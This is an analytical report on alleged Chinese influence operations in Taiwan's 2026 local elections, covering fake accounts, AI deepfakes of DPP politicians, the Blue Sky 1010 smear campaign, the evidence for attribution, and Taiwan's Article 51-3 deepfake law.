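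Word choice can also hint at where a writer comes from. People in Taiwan usually call a video *yingpian*, while people in mainland China say *shipin*. A post full of mainland words may come from a mainland writer or from a Taiwanese teenager who watches a lot of Chinese videos.

It is hard to tell whether a model wrote a short post because there is so little text to analyze. Combining everything an account has published helps. Operators can also rewrite a model's output, which can hide its origin. A real voter may use a chatbot to edit a complaint about parking, so partly machine-written text doesn't prove that an account is fake.

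Even a good test wrongly flags many genuine accounts when most of the accounts it checks are genuine. For example, if researchers check 100,000 genuine Taiwanese accounts with a test that wrongly flags only 1% of them, it will flag 1,000 real people. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Vanderbilt's tool.

Suppose 500 fake accounts are mixed in with the 100,000 genuine ones, and the test catches 90% of the fakes, or 450. It also wrongly flags 1,000 genuine accounts, so fewer than a third of the 1,450 suspects are fake. A test that is 99% accurate on real users can therefore still produce a list made up mostly of real users.

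A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the language test. If the researchers also checked whether accounts post in synchronised batches, and this check had the same error rates, about 10 of the 1,000 real people and 405 of the fakes would remain on the list. Nearly 98% of the accounts on the list would then be fake.

Real clues are rarely that independent. A Taiwanese engineer may list China as a location, use mainland words and dislike the DPP, all because of a job in Shanghai. An investigator who counted these as three separate signs would be far too confident that the account was fake.

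Meta identifies fake account networks mostly by their behaviour rather than their content. It said it found all the networks in its August report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and connections between accounts, which operators find hard to hide completely even with AI. For example, a better chatbot can improve the posts without hiding that an operator registered dozens of accounts in the same hour.

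Outside researchers can see only part of this, such as handles, creation dates, repeated text and posting times. Chia-Tzu Ho, a Taiwanese open-source researcher, studied 457 posts that the dating network had published over four days. Most appeared between 9am and 7pm, with a gap from noon to 1pm, which resembles office hours with a lunch break. Together with the batches of simultaneous posts, this pattern suggests that staff were loading messages into a scheduling program, combining human and automated work.

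### A hundred accounts and 25 million views

Doublethink Lab published further findings on 4 December, six days after the vote. According to CNA, the lab said suspected China-linked accounts on Threads had targeted the elections with thousands of posts, most of them critical of the DPP. Posts from 100 of the accounts drew more than 25 million views.

These 100 accounts were very different from most of the 2,700 that officials had reported to Meta. They posted about politics and averaged about 250,000 views each, whereas most of the accounts on the officials' list had no followers. An account can be widely read on Threads without many followers, which makes the contrast less strange.

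Doublethink Lab's main findings do not concern AI, and it describes the accounts only as "suspected". That caution matters more here than it did for the accounts nobody read, because a few very popular accounts could have drawn most of the 25 million views. If the lab mistook even three or four popular Taiwanese critics of the government for fakes, their posts could account for a large part of that total. The lab probably identified most of the accounts correctly, since it has years of experience with these networks and could also draw on the Vanderbilt study.

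### Which accounts were fake, and which used AI?

| Accounts | Fake? | Used AI? | Took part in politics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network from China that Meta removed in late 2025 | Yes | No sign of it | Yes, against the DPP |
| 294 dating profiles on Threads | Yes | For some photos | Not by 24 June |
| 163 Facebook pages | Coordinated, and mostly run from abroad | Not shown for the June posts | Not in the June posts |
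| Nearly 2,700 Threads accounts | Yes, and Meta agreed | Not shown | Officials said some did; Meta said none had posted on the election |
| About 260 accounts with AI videos | Officials thought so | Yes, according to officials | Yes, mostly against the DPP |
| Accounts in the Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab study | Probably | Some did | Yes |
| Doublethink Lab's December accounts | Suspected | Not shown | Yes, mostly against the DPP |

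The accounts in the Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab study come closest to what the DPP warned of in August. They posed as ordinary Taiwanese users and discussed politics as the vote approached, and some of them used AI. But the DPP had stressed AI's ability to copy Taiwanese vocabulary and tone, while the cyberborgs used AI for pictures and people wrote the text.

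## Did faked videos and recordings appear, and was there a last-minute surprise?

Faked videos of DPP politicians circulated for a year and a half before the vote, and in the last three days an anonymous account released a burst of sexual allegations against DPP candidates. In August the DPP had forecast a fake made with AI and released too late to answer. However, the best-documented AI fakes came early, and AI's role in the late allegations is unclear.

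### The "noxparable" videos

BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and The Reporter, an independent Taiwanese outlet, published a joint investigation in the week of the vote. They found more than 500 fake videos that a network linked to China had released since May 2025, according to 洪 (2026) in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. The videos drew tens of millions of views across several platforms, more than half of them in the four months before the vote.

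That is nearly one video a day for eighteen months, averaging at least 40,000 views. But a few popular videos could account for most of the views, and some viewers were probably outside Taiwan.

The campaign had been running for about fifteen months when the China Affairs Department issued its warning in August. The department cited only cases from 2024, although these videos would have supported its argument much better. Perhaps nobody in the party had yet realised that the videos were part of one campaign.

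It is odd that a covert network watermarked its videos, since a shared mark lets investigators connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. A contractor might want to show a client how much it had produced, or the makers may simply have wanted followers. Investigators can easily find videos that carry the watermark but could miss unmarked ones by the same people, so their count may be too low. Because anyone can repost a marked video, the watermark is better evidence of who made a clip than of who spread it.

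### Deception and mockery

The main targets were President Lai, former president Tsai and Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei. The videos ranged from false claims presented as fact to jokes that were unlikely to have fooled anyone.

| Content of the video | Meant to be believed? | Answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lai has a US green card (a permanent residence permit) and would abandon Taiwan in a war | Yes | His office called this completely untrue |
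| Shen takes drugs | Yes | Shen denied it; fact-checkers found the original clip |
| Tsai faked her doctorate from the London School of Economics | Yes | The university confirmed the degree in 2019 |
| Lai wears a McDonald's uniform or children's clothes | No | None needed |
| Tsai performs a popular dance | No | None needed |
| Shen fights Ko Chih-en, the KMT's candidate in Kaohsiung, in a classroom | Probably not | None needed |

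The network portrayed Ko and some other KMT candidates favourably. The classroom fight is strange campaign material, because Ko and Shen were running in different cities.

The 500 videos include mockery as well as attempts to deceive, and 洪 doesn't report how many there were of each. A fake video of Tsai dancing, for example, is technically a deepfake, but a voter who laughs at it hasn't been misled.

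Taiwanese satirists make similar material. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Eddy Yen-Ting Lin, 2026) gives the example of Wei Chun-yu, a KMT-affiliated video creator who joked about a cooking-oil scandal in July. Lianhe Zaobao's *从助选到介选 AI如何改变选战？* (2026) reported that the team behind "Principal Lyle", a hit during the 2025 recall campaign, released new satirical shorts in October, including one about Shen. The noxparable clips were often just as obviously jokes, but their makers hid their identities, whereas viewers can find out who Wei is and discount his jokes accordingly.

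Mockery is also useful to an operator because fact-checkers can't rate a McDonald's uniform true or false, and people share funny clips without asking whether they are accurate. The jokes probably also drew viewers to the deceptive videos, since someone who followed an account for the dancing would also have seen the claim about the green card.

The most effective faked video may be one that doesn't look political, such as traffic footage with no candidate in it, because people have little reason to suspect it. On 28 April a police officer in Tainan died after being hit by a student's motorcycle and then run over by a bus. Surveillance footage that later spread online seemed to show the student checking her motorcycle for damage and ignoring the victim, and users tracked her down and abused her. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found that somebody had altered the footage with AI, according to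 Newtalk's *台南警車禍畫面遭AI變造 專家揪出中國網軍操作* (2026). Doublethink Lab suspected that the clip came from a Chinese content farm.

### Shen and the drug video

The most widely circulated deepfake of the campaign put Shen's face on a man taking drugs. The clip lasts about 23 seconds and shows the man breathing out white smoke and looking dazed. Some accounts posted it with a caption claiming that old footage of Shen taking drugs had surfaced.

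Fact Link, a Taiwanese fact-checking group, investigated the clip. Ma Li-hsin, who runs its investigations, told Radio Free Asia that at first she only thought the man didn't look much like Shen. Her team then found the original, a Chinese internet user's video with the same background and small details. Someone had swapped the face and used AI to adjust the rest. Hsu Chih-chung, a specialist in detecting AI images at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, confirmed that AI had generated part of the clip.

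This is much stronger evidence than investigators had for the 2023 recording of Ko Wen-je, because anyone can compare the two videos side by side. Face swaps are easy to make because the forger starts with real footage, but a fact-checker may find that footage still online.

The accounts that first spread the clip on Threads, TikTok and Facebook looked unreliable. Fact Link found that one had posted a malicious deepfake before, one listed China as its location and another posted only political memes made with AI. A fourth, on Threads, had the same name as an Instagram account with no followers. These details are suspicious, but the meme account, for example, could belong to a Taiwanese hobbyist.

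Radio Free Asia reported the findings on 8 November, twenty days before the vote. Shen had time to deny the story and file a legal complaint, and newspapers had time to explain the trick. The video may still have damaged him, but it was not a last-minute surprise.

On 13 October, webindia123 reported that an official expected deepfakes in the Taipei race, and the clip bore out that forecast. The forecast was fairly safe, because the noxparable network had by then been producing fake videos of politicians for well over a year.

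### Faked recordings

Fake audio of Shen also appeared. Prosecutors in Taoyuan asked a court to detain a man suspected of spreading a deepfake recording of Shen, according to the headline of Yam's *男子涉散布沈伯洋深偽音檔 桃檢拘提聲押* (2026). On 5 November, Shen's campaign said Meta had taken down a fake recording of his voice 73 minutes after receiving a report, according to SETN's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息* (2026). The two reports may concern the same recording. The one Meta removed came out more than three weeks before the vote.

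The Taoyuan case shows that a fake attacking the DPP need not come from China. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation of all kinds by 16 November, and that 145 of them involved Taiwanese suspects. The most common type was a smear against a candidate or someone close to one. Cases rose quickly in October and November, as one would expect close to an election, whoever was responsible.

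The KMT had to deal with fakes too. One was a "movie poster" showing Chiang Wan-an, the party's mayor of Taipei, as a gun-carrying hero eliminating three opponents from other parties. It looked supportive, but it could have lost him votes if people had thought it was his own advertising. On 28 October his campaign denied making it and went to the police. Chew does not say whether anyone used AI to make the poster, and a competent designer could have made it without AI.

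### The officials' 2,150 videos

The officials counted more AI-generated videos than the BBC and The Reporter did, finding more than 2,150 from some 260 accounts. Those videos drew 2.35 million interactions, such as comments and shares, according to AsiaOne. That averages about eight videos per account and 1,100 interactions per video.

The two counts probably overlap, perhaps a good deal. Both cover AI-made videos that mainly attacked the DPP, both include material about Shen, and the reports came out within a week of each other. The audience figures are also compatible, since 2.35 million interactions on, say, 40 million views would be about 6%, a believable rate for short videos.

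There are also signs that the counts are not identical. Some of the videos on the officials' list accused Shen of bullying when he was a student, which 洪 does not mention among the themes. The officials were reporting to Meta, while the BBC and The Reporter followed the videos across several companies' platforms. The counting methods may differ too. If an operator uploads 500 clips from four accounts each, an investigator could count 500 videos or 2,000.

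Adding the two figures would therefore be wrong. If each counts distinct videos, the combined total is between about 2,150 (complete overlap) and 2,650 (no overlap). It could be lower if the officials counted copies.

The bullying videos are also hard to classify as true or false. Shen denies the allegation, and showing that a video is AI-generated doesn't settle what happened at his school, because people can use AI to illustrate true stories as well as invented ones.

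### The final week

The first news of the final week concerned operations that had started earlier. On 25 November, when Taiwanese media were reporting the BBC's findings, security agencies said that Beijing had set up content farms called "WeTalk" and "Freedom Guard" (自由衛隊), and Facebook pages. SETN's *北京介選又出招！設內容農場、臉書粉專 冒用台灣學者名義發文* (2026) reported that the farms and pages reposted news from pro-China media and published columns attacking the government under the names of dozens of well-known Taiwanese scholars. The operators used AI and fake accounts together to reach more people.

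A column under a stolen name works rather like a forged endorsement, but it doesn't fit the DPP's forecast of a late surprise, because the articles had come out before that week's disclosure and the scholars could disown them as soon as they heard of them.

The case that does fit is the anonymous account "Blue Sky 1010" (藍色天空1010). Its first video appeared in early November and named no DPP politician. *「洋流」為何選前崩盤？苦主現身揭「藍色天空1010」* (李, 2026) reports that the account began to link its stories to several of the party's candidates as the vote approached. The stories were sexual smears, and Shen was the best-known target.

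On 4 December, Taiwan AI Labs, a research organisation in Taipei, and the German Institute, Germany's representative office in Taiwan, published a study of the affair. It found that the account had released 90% of its allegations in the 72 hours before the election, according to SETN's *抹黑沈伯洋「藍色天空」手法全曝光！杜奕瑾揭641網軍跨戰場洗版* (2026). It also identified 641 accounts working together. These posted little but commented a great deal, which is an efficient way for an account with no followers to reach the audience of a popular post.

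李 reports that ordinary users who supported the KMT and the TPP also shared and discussed the story heavily before the vote. By then the 641 accounts may have mattered less than the real people who found the story interesting or useful.

### How Blue Sky 1010 worked

SETN's *藍色天空抹黃手法曝光！賈永婕發聲「可怕的陰謀」 釣沈伯洋回應了* (2026) describes a video creator's analysis of the account. According to the analysis, the account dropped hints one after another while the platforms' algorithms pushed them to more people, and the targets had no good way to prove their innocence. A hint is hard to refute because it leaves the audience to infer the accusation. A candidate who responds has to spell out the rumour first, which spreads it to people who had not heard it.

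Hsu Chin-huang, a political commentator who says the affair involved him too, thinks people believed the stories because they combined what sounded like eyewitness details with well-known names. Shen said after the vote that the aim was to set off a chain of clarifications, according to SETN's *「藍色天空」查出境外IP！苦主沈伯洋：平常沒關心政治的人還是容易中招* (2026). When a rumour involves several people, one person's denial leads reporters to the next. Shen also thought that people who don't usually follow politics were the most likely to believe the rumours. As a candidate, he is not a neutral source, but his explanation fits how the account worked.

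AI's part in this is harder to establish. SETN reports that somebody used AI to swap Shen's face into material connected with the affair. SETN's *九合一選前爆「藍色天空」抹黃沈伯洋 警政署揭：境外IP來自「這三國」* (2026) reports that the head of the Criminal Investigation Bureau discussed the case, in which the attackers had also circulated intimate videos, on 3 December. He added that the traffic came through foreign servers, but not how anyone had made the videos. There is no comparison with an original here like the one that settled whether the drug video was genuine.

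Taiwan AI Labs did find that the coordinated accounts used AI in one unusual way. To get around content moderation, they encouraged people to put questions to Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. An account that tells readers to ask a chatbot about a candidate makes no allegation itself, so moderators have little to remove. This tactic helps spread rumours, whereas the DPP had warned about AI being used to forge evidence.

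### Was it too late to rebut?

Shen's team denied the allegations at once. A television presenter named in the rumours said the story was made up and that she would take legal action. In that sense, Blue Sky 1010 came early enough for them to respond.

But Shen could deny the story much faster than anyone could disprove it. Fact Link debunked the drug video by finding the original clip, but a rumour about someone's private life has no original to find, and investigators need weeks to trace an anonymous source through foreign servers. When people voted on 28 November, they had only what the account and the candidates had said. The police announced their first findings five days after the vote, and Taiwan AI Labs published its study a day later.

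The DPP's forecast was therefore right about the timing and about the possible use of a scandal. It is less clear that AI was decisive, since hints, gossip and intimate videos could have had much of the same effect without it. No one has shown that Beijing was responsible. Taiwan AI Labs called the operation "highly localised", which could mean that Taiwanese people ran it or that outsiders knew the island well.

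No forged endorsement like the 2024 recording of Terry Gou is known to have appeared in the final week of the 2026 campaign. One could have circulated in private LINE chats without fact-checkers hearing of it, but it probably would not have influenced a whole city undetected, because a forgery that reaches many people in three days is likely to reach a journalist too.

### Why most of the fakes came early

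The department seems to have based its forecast on 2024, when the Gou recording appeared on election day. But YouTube quickly removed that recording, which showed how easily a plan that depends on one late release can fail. An operator who releases a video every day can continue even if platforms remove most of them, and learns which jokes and accusations people share.

AI also leaves little reason to save a fake for the moment when it would do the most damage. Waiting made sense when a convincing fake took a skilled editor several days, but a face swap now costs almost nothing to make.

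The two approaches also suit different aims, because a late forgery has to be believed at least until the polls close, while ridicule can work through repetition alone. The experts whom 洪 cites thought the noxparable campaign was meant to crowd out discussion of policy, set people against each other and weaken trust in democracy, as well as to hurt one party. Chen Fang-yu, a political scientist at Soochow University in Taipei, similarly told a forum in October that disinformation uses personal attacks to deepen existing disagreements, Chew reports. But distrust can't have been the only aim, because a network that wanted Taiwanese people to despise all their politicians would have mocked Ko Chih-en in the same way.

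Long campaigns are also easier to document. The BBC and The Reporter had eighteen months of watermarked videos to collect, while anyone studying Blue Sky 1010 had to rely mostly on three days of material from an anonymous source. There may therefore have been more late surprises than have been documented.

The early fakes may have made the late one more effective. By the last week, Taipei voters had already seen fakes portraying Shen as a drug user and a school bully, so another scandal might have surprised them less than it would have in May. But nobody has shown that the same people were behind all three stories, and repeated fakes could equally have led some voters to ignore the next one.

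## How strong is the evidence that Beijing was behind it?

There is good evidence that people in China ran some of the fake accounts and pages, and that accounts linked to a Chinese company spread some of the faked videos. The evidence that the Chinese government directed them is much weaker. Nobody has published an order, contract or payment record from a Chinese state body for any of the 2026 cases.

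### The steps of attribution

Anyone who blames Beijing for a fake online campaign is usually making four claims:

1. The content is false, or the account belongs to someone other than the person it presents.
2. Several accounts are working together.
3. The people running them are in China.
4. Those people work for the Chinese state, as employees or as contractors.

Many investigations trace an operation to China but do not establish who runs it. Graphika's *Falsos Amigos* describes 11 websites and 16 social media accounts and pages that almost certainly used AI to translate and summarise news from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. Graphika judged from technical traces that the operators were very likely in China. Although the network did little but recycle state news, Graphika could not attribute it to the Chinese state or any other specific actor.

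Proving that a state directed an operation usually requires material from inside it. Internal communications are the basis for linking Chinese law enforcement to Spamouflage, the network that promoted the "Secret History" videos in 2024. ASPI relied on the US Justice Department for those communications. The GoLaxy leak contains similar material, but only about one company and mostly from 2023 or earlier.

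### What each clue can show

| Clue | What it supports | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified characters or mainland words | The "Taiwanese" persona is false | Malaysians and Singaporeans use simplified characters too |
| Stated location in China | The operator is in China, weakly | Users can give a false location |
| Posting in office hours | Paid staff run the accounts | Taiwan, Hong Kong, Malaysia and the Philippines share Beijing's time |
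| Proxy addresses in Taiwan | The operator is hiding | They don't reveal where the operator is |
| Payment in yuan | The operator has access to Chinese banking | Private firms pay in yuan too |
| Link to a Chinese company | The accounts are coordinated, probably from China | The firm's customer may be unknown |
| Agreement with Beijing's messages | Beijing had a motive | Some Taiwanese people hold the same views |

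Language is the clue people most often overrate. On 30 October Shen addressed a forged recording containing accusations that he had sought personal gain in the United States and taken procurement kickbacks. He argued that it clearly came from abroad because it included *daonei* ("on the island"), a term used in China, SETN reported. But a Taiwanese forger could have picked up the word from Chinese media or a Chinese chatbot. If this was the recording in the Taoyuan case, someone in Taiwan probably helped spread it, wherever it came from.

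Posting during office hours is much better evidence of where a page is run when investigators also check public holidays. *【IORG研究】運用資訊科學 專家分析社群帳號活動*, by 劉, describes a researcher's study of about 200 million Facebook posts from 2020. Some pages had names such as "Chinese Nation" and administrators in Malaysia. They posted during Chinese office hours, which could fit either country because China and Malaysia share a time zone. But they also posted less on days when China had a holiday and Malaysia did not, which points to China.

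Checking whether accounts stop posting on holidays could distinguish an office in China from one in Taipei, because Chinese offices close for National Day at the start of October and Taiwanese ones don't. Chia-Tzu Ho's data on the dating profiles covers only four days, which is too short for this test. 洪 reports that the noxparable video network posted during normal working hours but doesn't mention checking holidays.

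Proxies can also mislead in either direction. A Chinese operator can appear to be in Taiwan, as in the Facebook network that Meta removed in late 2025, and a Taiwanese operator can appear to be overseas. Blue Sky 1010, the account that smeared DPP candidates in the final days, used foreign servers, but that doesn't show its operators were abroad. Taiwan's government had good reason to blame Beijing, but Kuo Shih-chieh, deputy head of the National Police Agency, was cautious when asked on 4 November whether election disinformation came from China. He told reporters it was hard to determine because people hide behind virtual private networks, according to Chew.

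Payments are harder to disguise. In that Facebook network, the yuan payments for advertising are the most useful clue because few people outside mainland China can easily pay in that currency. The payments are good evidence of a tie to China, but a Chinese marketing firm with no government client would also pay in yuan.

Agreement with Beijing's messages is the weakest evidence of its involvement, and relying on it can bias a search. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Artificial Applause* describes YouTube channels that used AI presenters to tell invented stories flattering Taiwan, such as Taiwanese doctors miraculously curing foreign nobles. The channels then turned to fictional diplomatic events where democracies defended Taiwan and criticised Chinese diplomats. Beijing is unlikely to have paid for these videos, and their makers probably just wanted views. Investigators who look only for fakes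 that help Beijing will miss material like this and overestimate China's share of the fakes.

Besides office hours, 洪 mentions that many comparable accounts claimed to be in Taiwan but used simplified characters, and that most listed locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. Together, these three clues make it likely that people in China ran the accounts. But they barely help distinguish a commercial firm from a government propaganda office, since either would leave all three.

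### The company called "Borderless"

The investigation by the BBC and The Reporter linked some of the accounts that spread the videos to a Chinese company called Borderless. According to 洪, Taiwan's National Security Bureau had accused the company of waging "cognitive warfare" (an effort to manipulate opinion) against Taiwan.

In January 2026, the bureau accused a company called the Wubianjie Group of running content farms through Facebook pages with Beijing's support, according to Focus Taiwan's *China uses fake news sites, accounts to spread misinformation against Taiwan* (2026). The pages attracted followers with sensational articles and then switched to politics.

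Wubianjie is also the subject of a July 2026 investigation by Doublethink Lab, which Newtalk reported. The lab had already connected the group to 549 fake accounts and 1,217 website domains. It placed the company's headquarters in Qinhuangdao, Hebei. An expert suspected a firm in the same province of running the 163 Facebook pages in June. "Borderless", "Boundless" and Wubianjie are almost certainly the same company, because the name, the business and the bureau's accusation all match.

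The July investigation began with the altered footage of the police officer's death in Tainan. Genuine footage showed the student and a man in a dark jacket checking her motorcycle once. In the altered version she checked it repeatedly, and a person in white appeared who had not been there. Doublethink Lab then traced the clip as follows:

- It found the earliest copy on a Threads account, where a comment linked to a content farm called 美食記 ("Food Notes").
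- The site's domain was registered in Qinhuangdao, as was a second domain to which the same account had linked.
- An identical story appeared on a domain that the lab had already confirmed as Wubianjie's.
- More than ten Facebook pages, with administrators in Malaysia, Hong Kong and the Philippines, shared the clip at the same time.

This is the best-documented link between a 2026 fake and a particular company. The shared story ties the clip to a domain the lab had already identified, which is stronger evidence than the registration city alone, since Qinhuangdao has plenty of other businesses. Together, they are strong evidence that the accounts were coordinated and good evidence that a firm in China ran them.

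The link to the noxparable videos is weaker because it concerns accounts that spread them, and content farms repost almost anything popular. Doublethink Lab said in July that this was one of the few times it had seen Wubianjie use AI video. By then the noxparable network had been releasing nearly a video a day for over a year. If Wubianjie had been making them, the lab would have missed most of its AI videos. It seems more likely that the company, or someone using its accounts, distributed videos that others had made.

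The bureau's claim of state support is also vague. The bureau said other Chinese firms ran fake accounts on instructions from the party's Central Publicity Department and the Ministry of Public Security, but it said only that Beijing had "supported" Wubianjie, which could mean anything from a contract to a tax break. Focus Taiwan's report includes no document or payment showing what the support was.

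Another Chinese internet company was in the news that July. 謝 and 林 (2026), in *涉助中共網軍假冒記者社交工程攻擊 2嫌緩起訴*, report that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau accused the company, based in Xiamen, of posing as international journalists to trick Taiwanese politicians and academics. The case did not involve content farms or the local elections.

### Who else could have done it?

The obvious alternative explanation for Wubianjie's activity is money. Its accounts copied news to the company's own websites, posted an eye-catching picture on social media and put the link in the comments, which is how a business attracts visitors to sell advertising. The crash video could also have been posted for clicks, since a tragedy with a villain attracts them. Doublethink Lab thought the video went beyond gossip for clicks because it influenced opinion about a prominent case and hurt the people involved, but neither effect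 is evidence of why it was posted.

The noxparable videos are harder to explain as an attempt to get views. Someone who only wanted views would have mocked KMT politicians as well, since plenty of DPP supporters would have shared those videos.

The makers might also have been private Chinese citizens with strong opinions. In 2024 the Taiwan FactCheck Center reported on deepfakes of Yu Pei-chen, a retired general who comments on politics in Taiwan. In one, released around the time of a Chinese military exercise, he seemed to promise to surrender as soon as Chinese troops landed. Yu said Chinese users began making many such videos after Beijing put him on a list of "Taiwan independence" figures that May. Shen was also a target.

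An official list can therefore start a wave of fakes even if officials instruct no one to make them, because patriotic users and creators who want an audience can learn from it whom to mock. Such videos would come from China and serve Beijing's purposes, but the state would not have commissioned them. The posting during office hours counts against this explanation for noxparable, since hobbyists tend to post in the evening.

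That leaves paid, one-sided political work, most likely done in China. The most plausible client is a party or government body, although a firm might have made the videos on its own initiative to impress future clients. A Taiwanese client could also have hired a Chinese firm. There is no evidence of this, but the script, the hours and the locations don't rule it out.

Taiwanese partisans spread some of the fakes. Ripple's *轉傳抹黑沈伯洋深偽片 鄭男遭訴求刑1年* reports that prosecutors indicted a man for forwarding a deepfake that smeared Shen. He may have believed the video and not known who made it. Chew reports that by mid-November the police had 193 Taiwanese suspects in election disinformation cases. But police can find suspects in Taiwan far more easily than in China, so this number doesn't mean that most of the disinformation was local.

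As Shen said in 2020, local partners may also work for a Chinese operation without sharing its politics, often for money. In the Xiamen case, two Taiwanese defendants supplied the company with LINE accounts, which would have made its fake journalists easier to trust. Prosecutors deferred the charges against both, so a court is unlikely to test the Investigation Bureau's claims about the company through their cases.

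### Were Shen's own supporters paid?

Shen's opponents made a similar accusation against his side. In mid-October, online posters praising him appeared across Facebook fan pages with the slogan "Yang wave unleashes its power!", a pun on his name. Hou Han-ting, a Taipei councillor from the pro-unification New Party, replied that it was "New Taiwan Dollars and online trolls unleashing their power", implying that Shen's campaign had paid for the praise.

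Hou may have been right that the posters were not spontaneous. Many pages using one slogan could be a sign of coordination, whether they praise a candidate or attack him. But campaigns and fan clubs often coordinate openly, and Chew's report gives no evidence that anyone paid for the posters. Chew discusses them as a possible case of "fake support", in which a hostile operator praises a candidate so clumsily that voters become suspicious, but that is also unproven. Hou's accusation needs the same kind of evidence as the DPP's, such as a payment or an instruction, and he had even less than the DPP did.

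### Beijing's sanctions on Shen

Beijing's hostility to Shen was official policy. Wu reports that the Chinese government labelled him a separatist, imposed sanctions on him and opened an investigation into his activities. No other candidate in the 2026 elections is known to have faced as much open pressure from Beijing.

Beijing has publicly punished Shen for his politics, which is good evidence of motive. It probably also wants him to lose the race for Taipei mayor, an office that is a traditional route to the presidency. State involvement in the videos of Shen is therefore more likely than it would be for a candidate Beijing had never mentioned.

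But his Taiwanese rivals also wanted him to lose, and for some of the same reasons. The sanctions may also have encouraged private Chinese users to make fakes of him, as Yu thought had happened in his own case. Beijing also had less need to act in secret because it could act openly, though it has often done both.

### How far does each case get?

| Case | Fake and coordinated? | Run from China? | For the state? |
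|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook network that Meta removed in late 2025 | Yes | Yes, according to Meta | Not shown |
| Dating profiles on Threads | Yes | Probably | Lin could not establish a definite link |
| 163 Facebook pages | Coordinated | Partly, with others in Hong Kong and Malaysia | Not shown |
| Threads accounts that officials reported to Meta | Yes | "China or Russia", according to officials | Officials thought so |
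| Noxparable videos | Yes | Probably | Plausible but unproven |
| Altered crash footage | Yes | Very probably, by Wubianjie | Rests on the National Security Bureau's word |
| Doublethink Lab's December accounts | Suspected | Suspected | Not shown |
| Blue Sky 1010 | Coordinated | Unknown | Unknown |

The case that hurt Shen most at the end of the campaign may also be the one with the least evidence against Beijing.

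### How independent are the sources?

Much of this evidence came through Doublethink Lab, which traced the crash footage, worked with the Vanderbilt researchers and published the December findings on Threads. Shen, the main target of the 2026 videos, headed the lab in 2020 and helped to build the field of research that investigates such campaigns. The Cipher Brief's *China's Disinformation Offensive in Taiwan* later quoted Shen, by then a DPP legislator, on how his team had reported suspicious websites to Facebook, which blocked them.

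The lab's judgement calls, such as which accounts to study and which to call "suspected", should be treated with care, because a group that set out to find Chinese influence may look less hard at fakes that help the DPP. Its findings on matters such as domain registrations and matching articles should not be dismissed for that reason, since others can check them. The Taiwan FactCheck Center separately established that the crash footage was altered, though that case involved no candidate. The lab and its Vanderbilt partners also reported that they had found no highly targeted messages, which did not support the DPP's warning.

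Taiwan's officials are also an interested party, and those who briefed Reuters did so anonymously. Reuters saw internal reports, so the officials were not making up the figures, but the reports' conclusions could still be wrong. One report placed the operators in China or Russia, though only 1% of the accounts listed Russia as their location. If the report based its conclusion on those listings, officials were relying heavily on one of the weakest clues.

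In October the National Security Bureau told the legislature that it had detected more than 2.5 million controversial messages from China in nine months, about 48% more than the year before, according to Chew. No agency can trace that many messages one by one, so the total depends on whatever rule the bureau used to label a message Chinese.

Meta is the most useful check on the officials because it has its own data and partly disagreed with them. It agreed that the accounts were fake but denied that they had posted about the election. Meta has an interest in playing down the problem, so its agreement deserves a lot of weight and its denial somewhat less. The BBC and The Reporter, which also had no stake in the election, documented the videos themselves.

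The reports on Wubianjie are less independent of one another than they look. The bureau, Doublethink Lab, and the BBC and The Reporter have all linked the company to operations against Taiwan, but the bureau had said it was working with fact-checking groups and platforms, so they may have shared leads. The bureau's accusation is the only direct evidence that the company has ties to Beijing. The bureau may have intercepted messages or have a source inside the company, but it has not published any such evidence.

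## What did Taiwan and the platforms do, and did it work?

Taiwan has a law on election deepfakes, but no candidate is known to have completed its procedure before the 2026 vote. Reporting a fake directly to the platform sometimes worked much faster. The police action that drew the most attention concerned a satirical film that a KMT supporter had made under his own name.

### How Article 51-3 works

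In December 2022 the interior ministry drafted a ban on using deepfakes to sway elections, the Taipei Times reported. The legislature passed the resulting amendments in May 2023, and they became law on 9 June, according to minutes from the Chiayi County Election Commission (嘉義縣選舉委員會, 2023). That was two months before the fake recording of Ko Wen-je reached newsrooms.

Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act, as the Taipei City Government publishes it, sets out these steps:

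1. A candidate, or someone planning to stand, learns of a fake recording or video of themselves on air or online. In a recall vote, the official facing removal and the person leading the recall have the same right.
2. They fill in a form and pay the police to examine the material.
3. If the police find that it is a deepfake, the candidate sends their findings to the broadcaster or platform with a written demand, and a copy to the election commission.
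4. Within two days, a broadcaster must stop showing the material, and a platform must remove it or restrict access to it.
5. A company that fails to act faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about US$6,000 to US$310,000). If it misses a new deadline, the authorities can fine it again.

The Act defines a deepfake as false words or actions produced with technology and convincing enough for others to believe. An obvious joke therefore does not count as a deepfake, even with a skilfully copied voice.

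For at least six months, the company must also keep the material, its usage records and any details of who paid to publish it. This could help investigators trace a fake after the vote.

The Act also bars platforms from accepting campaign advertising from buyers in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or foreign countries. Platforms must keep each advertisement, and a record of the audience the buyer selected, for four years. Those records could show whether anyone paid to send different messages to different groups of voters in 2026. Researchers looking for tailored messages lacked this kind of evidence. The records would not cover unpaid posts by fake accounts.

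Spreading a damaging falsehood to influence an election is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or up to seven if the offender uses a deepfake of a candidate.

### Why candidates did not use it

As of May 2026, the Central Election Commission had received no removal requests under the article. By then the law had been in force during a presidential election and two rounds of recall votes. The commission disclosed the figure after Eddy Yen-Ting Lin urged its open-data advisers to publish it, and Taiwanese newspapers repeated it in late September.

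Lin blames the law's design, first because it protects so few people. President Lai and former president Tsai were among the main targets of the "noxparable" videos, but they could not have used the procedure because neither was a candidate in 2026.

The right to request an examination also applies for only a short time. It begins with the official election notice, which Lin says usually comes 40 to 120 days before the vote, and ends the day before the vote. The Ko recording appeared five months before the 2024 election, and the noxparable videos began a year and a half before the 2026 election.

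The definition is also a problem because the Act doesn't say how to decide when a fake is convincing enough, and it leaves that decision to the police instead of a court. Lin objects that this lets the police decide what is deception and what is satire.

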